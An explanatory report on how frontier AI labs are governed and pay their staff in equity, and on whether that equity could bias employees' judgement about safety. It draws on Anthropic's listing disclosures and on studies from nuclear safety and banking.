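# Staff pay, safety culture and internal disputes at frontier AI labs

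## What are the frontier AI labs, and how do they pay and govern?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). They say publicly that safety guides their decisions. They also pay their researchers and engineers largely in equity, a share in the company's ownership or profits, so an employee who doubts that a model is safe to release often owns equity that will gain value if the model sells well. How much this matters depends partly on who controls the company, how the equity works, and how managers treat people who raise doubts.

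### Who appoints the board

A company's directors hire and dismiss its chief executive and approve its largest decisions. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, but none of the five labs works exactly that way.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are both parts of listed companies. DeepMind's parent is Alphabet, which also owns Google. Shareholders elect the directors of Alphabet and Meta, but the founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority at Meta.

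xAI has ended up in a similar position. It merged with X, the former Twitter, and the rocket company SpaceX then bought the result, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) recounts. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026. Musk held 85.1% of its votes at the time of the filing, and in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, the company tells investors that one special class of his shares is enough to elect a majority of the board.

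OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Their rules for choosing directors are quite different.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the rest.

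Outsiders disagree about one detail. Delaware's attorney general announced that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint and remove the Group's directors, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's original plan, reads the power to remove them as non-exclusive, which would leave room for someone else to dismiss directors as well. Transformer also noted a more practical limit: the two boards had almost the same members, so the directors of the nonprofit were mostly overseeing themselves. (The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed a director, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has no vote on the Group's board.)

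Two bodies share control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the business. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that investors in the ordinary shares, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, divide the other 49.9%.

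Ownership and control are largely separate at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns about 1.3% of the company, while Amazon owns close to 11% and Alphabet nearly 10%, both in non-voting shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, is therefore a large investor in one of DeepMind's main rivals. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and can only choose directors who might do so.

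The public benefit form also does not determine what a board will do. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but they decide how to weigh them. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but a board could also weigh the same considerations and favor commercial interests. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. Delaware's attorney general said that they may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all on safety and security issues.

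### From grant to sale

Whether a lab is publicly listed affects how easily its staff can sell their shares. Employees of Alphabet and Meta can sell on the open market, subject to their company's trading rules. OpenAI is still private, so its staff have to wait for a chance to sell, as Anthropic's staff did until November 2026.

Joan, an invented engineer, joins an invented private lab. (The numbers are for easy arithmetic and are not typical of the industry.) Her salary is $200,000 a year. Her bonus target is 15%, so she receives another $30,000 in cash if she and the company meet their goals for the year. Neither payment depends directly on what the company will be worth in five years.

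The value of Joan's equity depends on the lab's share price. The shares are worth $20 each when she arrives, and the lab grants her 2,400 stock options and 2,400 restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is the right to buy a share later at the exercise price, which the company sets on the day of the grant and which is $20 in Joan's case. An RSU is a promise to give her a share once she has met certain conditions. If the share price rises to $50, each option is worth $30 to her and each RSU $50. If it falls to $15, each RSU is still worth $15, but the options would be worth nothing if she had to cash them in that day. Anthropic staff may hold options, RSUs, shares or some combination, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from Aspiriant, a wealth-management firm that has lab employees among its clients.

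Joan earns this equity over four years, a process known as vesting. Her contract has a one-year cliff, which means she gets no equity if she leaves before completing twelve months. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant vests at once (600 options and 600 RSUs), and 50 of each vest every month after that. Companies want vesting to encourage staff to stay. In the law firm Cooley's model text for a prospectus, the company calls equity awards "an important retention tool".

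Vesting does not yet give Joan cash. At a private company, RSUs often carry a second condition, that the company must list or be sold before staff receive the shares. Otherwise, staff could owe tax on shares they can't sell. The usual exception is a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their holdings to investors or back to the company. Joan's lab arranges one in month 30 at $50 a share. Anyone with two years' service can sell up to 20% of their vested holdings. Joan has 1,500 vested options and 1,500 vested RSUs, so she can sell 600 shares. The lab waives the second condition for 600 of her RSUs, and she receives $30,000 before tax.

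Employees of private AI labs usually have few ways to turn equity into money besides buybacks and tender offers, and they have no say over when these happen. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years at the company, who could each sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. In an OpenAI tender at the end of 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank was the buyer, and staff could sell only units they had held for more than two years, according to Fortune (2024). They had until 24 December to decide.

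In month 48 Joan's grant has fully vested and the lab lists at $80 a share. The lab delivers the shares for her remaining 1,800 RSUs. She owes income tax on their full value, $144,000, and the lab sells 40% of them to cover the bill, which leaves her 1,080 shares. She also has 2,400 options, each worth $60 at that price. Her holding is worth $230,400 before any tax on the options, but she cannot sell because she has agreed to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell all their shares. When the lock-up ends six months later, the share price has dropped to $60 and the same holding is worth $160,800.

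Lock-ups exist because a rush of insider sales can push the share price down. Anthropic warns of this in its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Anthropic releases shares in stages. Staff could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The co-founders must hold most of their shares for 365 days, Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported.

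After those first two windows, most Anthropic staff must sell shares through a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment to the number, price and date of a sale. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Most large technology companies reserve such plans for executives. An Aspiriant adviser told Business Insider that the policy could make it easier for Anthropic's leaders to discuss sensitive information with staff, because staff could no longer trade on it at short notice.

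For years OpenAI gave staff its own instrument, profit participation units (PPUs), instead of options or RSUs. It did so because investors in its for-profit arm bought a right to profits rather than ordinary shares, as Sherwood News explained. Holders paid no exercise price, and sales were typically taxed as capital gains, whereas the newer RSUs may trigger income tax when the company lists, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026). Staff could sell PPUs in tender offers, and Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes an early one. Fortune's source referred to RSUs in the 2024 sale, but grants that old were probably PPUs. OpenAI says that since its restructuring, all equity holders in the Group own the same kind of ordinary stock.

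### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a report on the causes of the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The panel did not say exactly what it meant, and others used it loosely. The panel later defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they warrant, "as an overriding priority".

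The panel divided this into two parts. Management provides a framework that includes clear responsibilities, enough staff and money to work without undue haste, and an internal safety unit that reports to senior managers. Staff at every level have to respond to it by asking what could go wrong, stopping when something unexpected happens, and telling others what they find.

The history of Chernobyl is evidence against reading this as a demand that workers be more careful. The 1986 report attributed the accident mainly to the operators' actions. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the same panel attributed it mainly to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and also discussed failures of regulation and management across the Soviet nuclear industry.

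In the 1991 report, the panel wrote that incentives at a plant should depend on safety performance as well as production. It also wrote that managers should treat mistakes mainly as something to learn from, and that although they must discipline gross negligence, they should not punish people in ways that encourage them to hide errors. Equity at the labs fits the first rule rather badly, because a share price may respond to a model's sales within days, but to a safety lapse only if investors hear of it.

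The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines a nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment to put safety over competing goals. One of the nine traits it lists is that staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC had already issued a policy on retaliation in 1996, after managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut punished whistleblowers.

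Safety culture differs from safety policy, the written rules, and from safety research, the technical work of finding and fixing dangers in models. Suppose Joan tests a new model two days before its launch and gets a worrying but ambiguous result. Researchers designed the test, and a policy may specify the score at which the lab must delay the launch. Culture covers whether Joan reports the result, whether her manager gives her time to repeat the test, and whether anyone holds the report against her afterwards. A lab can do excellent research under a detailed policy and still handle her result badly. The panel similarly wrote that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

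This makes culture hard to inspect. The IAEA later cautioned that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documents and procedures might not reveal how strong a plant's safety culture was. Organisations' descriptions of themselves are no more reliable. The panel had expected every organisation to respond to its advice with "But this is what we do already". Anthropic told investors in its filing that it has "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment", and OpenAI claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Neither statement shows what happens to someone like Joan. Nuclear plants at least have licences, inspectors and long records of unplanned shutdowns and radiation exposure, while AI labs have no agreed counterpart to those records.

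### How pay, culture and disputes connect

Pay may affect judgement. In the months before the listing, Joan has 1,800 RSUs and 2,400 options, whose value all depends on one share price. Even if she is honest, she may find a reassuring reading of an ambiguous test a little more convincing than she otherwise would. Equity may also make her more careful, since she cannot sell most of it for years and an accident in that time could wipe out its value. We cannot tell from the form of her pay alone which effect is larger.

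A lab's culture determines whether managers listen to objections. When they do, the lab can catch mistakes even if most of its staff have a financial reason to overlook them, because only one person needs to point out the problem. How independent that person's judgement is makes little difference if managers ignore the objection.

Outsiders seldom see any of this directly. Much of what they know comes from disputes in which people resign publicly, sue or talk to journalists. This sample is skewed because satisfied employees rarely publish open letters, and unhappy employees may stay quiet to protect their equity or because a contract stops them from speaking. A lab with many public disputes may have a worse culture than a quiet one, or its staff may find it easier to talk.

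## How much are staff paid, and in what form?

Anthropic gives the clearest figures because it is seeking to list its shares, which requires a US company to disclose its accounts and its top executives' pay. OpenAI is private and publishes no equivalent figures. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX report stock pay only for the whole company, so their figures include staff in other businesses, such as advertising and rockets. Most of what outsiders know about the pay of AI staff at these four companies comes from journalists' sources, and some of it comes from competitors.

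### What Anthropic's filing shows

Salaries are the smaller part of staff pay. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job, arranging executives' schedules and handling expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year and said equity would be a major part of the total, according to Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* (2026).

NDTV Profit (2026), citing Anthropic's S-1 prospectus of 26 October 2026, reports that the company's expense for stock-based pay was $286 million in the first half of 2025, $1.2 billion in all of 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. The last figure is about 13.5% of the $16.29 billion in revenue that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives for the same six months. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts Anthropic's headcount at about 940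 at the end of 2024 and roughly 2,300 a year later. Dividing the 2025 expense by the midpoint of those two headcounts gives about $740,000 per employee, though such fast growth makes this a rough estimate.

Even that is too low, because it leaves out RSUs. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vested over four years of service, but none of those vested until the registration statement for its listing took effect. When it did, an engineer halfway through her four years went from owning none of these shares to having earned half of them. As of 30 June, Anthropic did not treat a listing as probable under the accounting rules, so it had recorded no expense for RSUs.

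If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have immediately recorded $2.9 billion of RSU expense for work that staff had already done. It expected to recognise a further $23.7 billion over about 2.1 years on average. These figures are accounting expenses, not cash owed to anyone. They also differ from what the shares are worth, because accountants generally fix the cost of such an award on the day of the grant, and Anthropic's share price then rose steeply. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), staff held RSUs over 1.03 billion shares by 30 September. At the listing price of $83, those shares are worth about $85 billion.

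After 30 June, Anthropic's board approved another 91 million RSUs worth $5.8 billion (Protos, 2026). Spread evenly over the 5,300 people the company employed in September, that would be about $1.1 million each.

### Why the average misleads

Options make up most of the older equity. Anthropic valued all outstanding options at $98.205 billion on 30 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That value is net of the exercise price, which averaged $2.89. Spread across 5,300 staff, it would average about $18.5 million per person.

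That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. It divides the option value in June by the headcount in September. Mediafax gives an option value of about $119 billion for 30 September, which would raise the average to $22.5 million. The calculation also counts only current staff, although former employees can hold options. Only $50.077 billion of the June total, about half, had vested, and the rest depended on people staying.

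Unequal holdings distort the average most. An equal split of the 1.77 billion options outstanding in September would give each employee about 334,000, but Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million when he joined in 2024. Someone hired in the summer of 2026 may have had only RSUs, which the average excludes.

An employee's start date can greatly affect how much their equity is worth. Suppose Anthropic grants two engineers RSUs worth $300,000 each, converting the sum into shares at the price of its latest funding round. The first joins in March 2025, when the price is $5.61 a share, and gets about 53,500 shares. The second joins in May 2026, when it is $58.90, and gets about 5,100. At $83 a share, the first grant is worth $4.4 million and the second $423,000. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a platform that tracks private companies' shares, told CNN that joining early mattered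 more financially than being senior.

Outside estimates of how many Anthropic staff became rich differ widely. Hill estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, held more than $1 million, and that about 600 held more than $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 people, including former staff, held more than $1 million. The filing doesn't show how the equity is distributed, so it can't be used to check either estimate.

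### What the executives received

The filing gives individual figures for three people. Dario Amodei's 2025 package totaled $17.96 million (Financial Express, 2026): $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in RSUs, $4.03 million in options and $4.01 million in other items, including $2.75 million for personal security. Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.41 million, with the same salary and equity. Rao received $720,250.

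Rao's pay looks low beside the others' only because the table covers one year and omits his 2024 options. Those options let him buy shares at $1.30. Had he kept the whole grant, it would have produced a gain of about $1.14 billion before tax at the listing price. The Amodeis' 2025 figures record RSUs at their value when granted, so they leave out later changes in value. At the end of the year, each held 1,717,000 unvested RSUs, worth about $30.3 million then and about $142 million at the listing price.

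Pay rose again in 2026. The Amodeis now have salaries of $1.38 million each and Rao has a salary of $1.25 million. All three received new options and RSUs in February. In October they signed severance agreements that give each of them twelve more months of vesting on time-based awards if Anthropic dismisses them without cause.

### Selling before and after the listing

In Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer, holders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. According to Protos, the sellers included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's share sales for staff were smaller than OpenAI's.

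With hindsight, selling early was expensive. An employee who took the full $2 million allowed in Anthropic's 2025 buyback, which used the March 2025 price, gave up the equivalent of about 357,000 of today's shares. They were worth $29.6 million at the listing. (Nobody knew that then, and someone whose savings are all in one private company has good reason to take $2 million.)

A lock-up now limits when staff can sell their shares. On the first trading day, current and former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares in total, according to Financial Express. The second window for staff opens after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, when up to 1.7 billion shares become eligible for sale. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, follows the results for the first quarter of 2027. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German guide for investors,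 gives 17 May as the latest date for it. The founders may sell up to 29% of their locked holdings at that release. Holders may well sell less than these limits allow.

The lock-up did not prevent Dario Amodei from selling 3.4 million shares in the offering itself, for about $280 million. Rao sold 830,000 on 27 November for $75 million, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

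Staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and the value of the rest moved with the market. The table shows the pre-tax gains of a hypothetical employee who keeps 10,000 vested options at $2.91, the average exercise price in September.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Gain on 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $800,900 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1,085,900 |
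| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $942,600 |
| 20 November, close | $88.65 | $857,400 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $790,000 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $709,400 |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | $1,230,900 |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut* gives the prices for the first two trading days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* gives the 24 November close, the first below the listing price, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low a day later. The employee lost about 35% of her paper gain between the first trade and the low. By 4 December the price had risen well above where it had started, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a market report from the same German site.

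The fall would have left recent recruits with much smaller gains than holders of old options. Protos calculates that Anthropic's board valued the shares at about $71.43 at the end of September. At the low, RSUs granted at that value were worth only 3% more than that, whereas old options still showed a gain of more than 24 times their exercise price.

### OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees, based on financial figures OpenAI had shown investors. That is about twice the rough Anthropic figure for the same year, but much of the gap may be due to accounting, since Anthropic's expense did not yet include RSUs. The OpenAI figure is also an average, so it is misleading in the same ways.

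In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting from its research teams, OpenAI gave special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The Verge reported that the awards ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. OpenAI would pay each award quarterly over two years, in cash, stock or a mix of the two, so a recipient who left after six months would lose most of it.

OpenAI has also let staff sell large amounts of stock. One such sale was pending when its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion, Bloomberg reported. The company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so some eligible people evidently chose to keep their shares. OpenAI has indicated that it may list in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble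 delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Its prospectus would replace most of these press figures with official ones.

### What Meta offered in 2025

In June 2025 Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and even more in yearly pay. He was describing a competitor's offers while trying to keep his own employees, so his account may not be fully reliable.

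Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was exaggerating Meta's offers, in remarks that The Verge obtained. He said that only a few people in senior roles had received offers as large as Altman described, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that month, wrote publicly that they had not received $100 million to sign.

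Some individual packages were still very large. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg. Up to $100 million of that could come in the first year. The Wall Street Journal described a Meta offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, potentially worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and said the value of any package depended on its share price.

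Meta's own statements support only the claim that it made a small number of very large offers, spread over years and partly in stock. The exact sums for Deitke and Tulloch come from unnamed sources. No filing will confirm them, because US rules require a company to publish individual pay only for its directors and top executives.

Google DeepMind competed in the same market with less publicity. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DeepMind had offered some top researchers packages worth $20 million a year and had shortened vesting on some grants from four years to three.

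### The shrinking cliff

Competition changed the terms of equity as well as the amounts. A one-year cliff had long been standard at start-ups, and Rao's 2024 grant followed it: a quarter of his options vested after twelve months and the rest monthly. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and that xAI had made a similar change in late summer. Anthropic's cliff was reportedly six months in 2026. Google and Meta, whose shares trade publicly, had already stopped using cliffs for most staff.

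If Joan, the hypothetical engineer with 2,400 options and 2,400 RSUs, leaves after seven months, she gets nothing under a one-year cliff. With a six-month cliff or no cliff, she has earned seven forty-eighths of the grant, or 350 options and 350 RSUs.

OpenAI told staff that dropping its vesting cliff would let new recruits take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. The change also makes a job offer more attractive to someone who would be giving up unvested equity elsewhere. Without a cliff, recruits have less reason to stay through their first months, though the other three years of vesting still give them a reason to stay.

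### Why so few people command so much

In the same Reuters report, estimates of the number of elite researchers ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. Few people have designed or run the training of a frontier model, because few organisations can afford it. Universities can teach the mathematics but can't offer practice at that scale.

A good idea is worth more when a lab spends heavily on computing. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year, according to coverage summarised by MarketBeat. If one researcher found a way to get 1% more out of that computing, the improvement would be worth about $700 million, far more than a $20 million pay package. This calculation overstates one researcher's value, because large teams test and build on most ideas and nobody can know in advance who will have the useful one. But a lab that expects a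 competitor to offer such packages has a reason to offer them too.

One very high offer raises pay for people who never received it, because a lab that matches it has to explain the difference to everyone else on the team. OpenAI's awards to 1,000 people suggest how far the cost can spread. By contrast, Amodei said on the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 that Anthropic paid staff at set levels and would not negotiate individual exceptions to match Meta, because that would be unfair to colleagues of equal skill.

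Anthropic could keep the policy partly because its equity was rising so fast. Benson said that few staff had left, and that employees understood what they would give up by leaving. But pay doesn't fully explain why staff stayed. In 2025, before Meta's summer offers and most of the rise in Anthropic's share price, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

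## Can equity and bonuses bias judgement about safety?

Staff at frontier labs often hold much of their wealth in their employer's equity. Delaying a model, or warning the public about it, may lower the value of that equity. If the model later causes an accident, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. So an employee who thought only about her own money would accept more risk than the public would want.

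Suppose an employee holds 100,000 Anthropic shares worth $7.4 million at $74 each, close to their lowest price in November 2026. If a delay cuts the price by 5%, she loses $370,000. That is about a year's base salary at the lower end of the range for Anthropic's staff software engineers, a senior grade. Free Press Journal gives the range as $350,000 to $850,000.

The delay also protects her from some losses. Suppose a serious accident would cut the share price by 60%, taking $4.44 million off her holding, and the delay lowers the chance of one from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $44,400 to her on average, about an eighth of what the delay costs her. She would break even only if the delay lowered the chance by more than eight percentage points. The number of people hurt affects this calculation only through the share price.

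The loss varies widely between colleagues. A recruit who received about 5,100 shares in May 2026 would lose roughly $19,000 from the same delay, while Dario Amodei, who holds about 1.3% of the company, would lose around $800 million.

The 5% is invented, and I think it's the weakest step in the argument, because caution may not lower the price at all. In *Scoop*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic turned down business on principle, by refusing the US military unrestricted use of its models and by limiting access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. It isn't clear that either choice reduced revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the US app store charts.

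### Dishonesty, motivated reasoning and selection

If the incentive is real, it could work in several ways. An employee might know that a test result is alarming and keep quiet about it out of conscious self-interest. She might instead believe a reassuring interpretation because she wants it to be true, perhaps rerunning only the tests with alarming results. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A third possibility is selection, in which nobody's judgement changes, but people who think the work is too dangerous turn down the job or quit, leaving staff who sincerely agree with each other.

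Punishing liars deters lying but not motivated reasoning. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, found that motivated reasoning can persist even when people are rewarded for accuracy. They gave pairs of people the file of a Texas road-accident lawsuit, assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and offered a small cash prize for predicting the judge's award. When people knew their role before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

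The prize gave both sides a reason to report what they believed, so the gap probably reflects biased reading more than lying. To reduce this bias, a lab could decide which results would stop a launch before anyone sees the test results. This would only partly help, since staff already know they own shares when they write the rule.

Anthropic has tried to address selection in its job interviews. Every candidate has a culture interview, and one applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may explain why other applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest candidates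 were hearing it in 2025. In one unverified post, a person wrote that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

The question is a weak filter. Candidates can read about it in advance, and Bloomberg reported that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Saying the right thing requires no sacrifice, so the question may favor people who are good at sounding committed. Anthropic probably learns more by refusing to negotiate pay, because a candidate with a better offer elsewhere has to give something up to accept.

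Amodei's concern has continued since the listing. He wants new hires to care about more than money and asks them to tell rival companies why they turned them down, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. The emphasis may have been different for investors, since the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

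### What happened when banks paid for risk

Banking offers the best evidence, because banks make many similar decisions and can see later which ones went wrong. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied a large US bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based partly on lending volume. These officers' loans were about 28% more likely to default than those of colleagues who stayed on salary.

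That result does not show whether the officers knowingly approved bad loans. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper, 2015) comes closer to an answer. In its experiment, 209 experienced Indian loan officers made over 14,000 assessments of real past applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay rewarded approvals rated loans as less risky than officers whose pay depended on how the loans performed. The incentives also changed which loans the officers approved.

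Equity differs from a volume bonus because its owner also bears losses, and so may take more care. The 2008 financial crisis is a fairly good test of whether that happens. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) compared nearly 100 large US banks. Banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and did worse on some measures. The chief executives had mostly kept their shares and lost about $30 million on average.

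So large personal stakes did not make these executives careful enough, apparently because they didn't see the crash coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) found the same lack of foresight among less senior managers. They compared the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities to those of lawyers and stock analysts. The managers had not sold their houses early or bought more cautiously, and some had bought more property near the peak.

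*The Wages of Failure* (Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, 2010) argues that counting only executives' losses in the crash ignores the money they had already taken out. Between 2000 and 2008, when both banks collapsed, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. On this view, equity exposes people to disaster only until they sell it. Employees at AI labs can sell in tender offers or when a lock-up ends, and may then have enough money to live on whatever happens to the company.

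### Bonuses for safety, deferral and clawbacks

If pay can encourage risk, a company might also use it to encourage care. But such schemes can easily measure the wrong thing, as an example from heavy industry shows. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Safety made up a quarter of its executives' bonus formula that year, measured by the frequency and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet. By those measures 2010 was Transocean's safest year, and it paid out part of the safety bonus. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

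BP had made a similar mistake at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's bonus scheme measured safety by the rate of personal injuries. Slips and falls happen often enough to count, but their rate is a poor indicator of whether a tank is about to overflow.

Pressure on a listed company to meet profit forecasts can also affect safety, even without a bonus formula. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel compared injury records at US workplaces with their owners' financial results. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher when a company met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending seemed to explain part of the difference. This is a correlation, but it is relevant to labs that are listed or plan to list.

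Deferral makes staff wait for a bonus, and a clawback lets the company take back money it has already paid. Both are meant to deal with harm that appears late. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna (2021) studied the pay rules, including deferral, that British regulators imposed on banks after the crisis. The banks afterwards contributed less risk to the financial system, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Deferral also had a drawback in the Indian experiment, where a reward for good lending did less to make loan officers screen applications carefully when they had to wait three months for their bonuses.

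Clawbacks can lead managers to switch to another way of manipulating profits. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that the total amount of manipulation did not fall after US companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks. Managers used fewer accounting adjustments to improve reported profits, but made more changes to the business itself for the same purpose, such as cutting research spending.

The finding about loan officers' judgement seems to apply best to AI labs, because assessing an ambiguous risk is close to what a lab's safety staff do. But a loan officer decides alone and is paid for each decision, while a lab engineer is one of many people who influence a launch, and the value of her equity depends on many other things. Banks also learn within a few years which loans were bad. Labs have no comparable history of serious accidents, so a safety bonus would probably reward something easy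 to count, as Transocean's did.

Researchers could directly test whether equity biases judgement by comparing Anthropic employees who do similar work but whose holdings differ tenfold because they joined a year apart. If it does, those with more equity should on average find the same test results more reassuring, after accounting for experience. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

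### Does any lab pay for safety?

None of the five labs appears to have publicly described a bonus, equity grant or promotion rule that depends on safety outcomes, though they may have internal schemes. Managers can also reward careful work in ordinary reviews, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

The nearest example is in cybersecurity at Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. In 2024, after hackers broke into US officials' email accounts, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals and made security part of every employee's performance review. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, asked for a lower cash bonus that year and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. Progress on security is easier to check than progress on AI safety, because a company can work through a list of known weaknesses.

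A lab could give the final decision on a launch to people who own no equity, or pay its safety reviewers in cash. Reviewers' pay would then not depend on the share price, but they might earn far less than the colleagues whose models they review, and the best of them might move to other teams.
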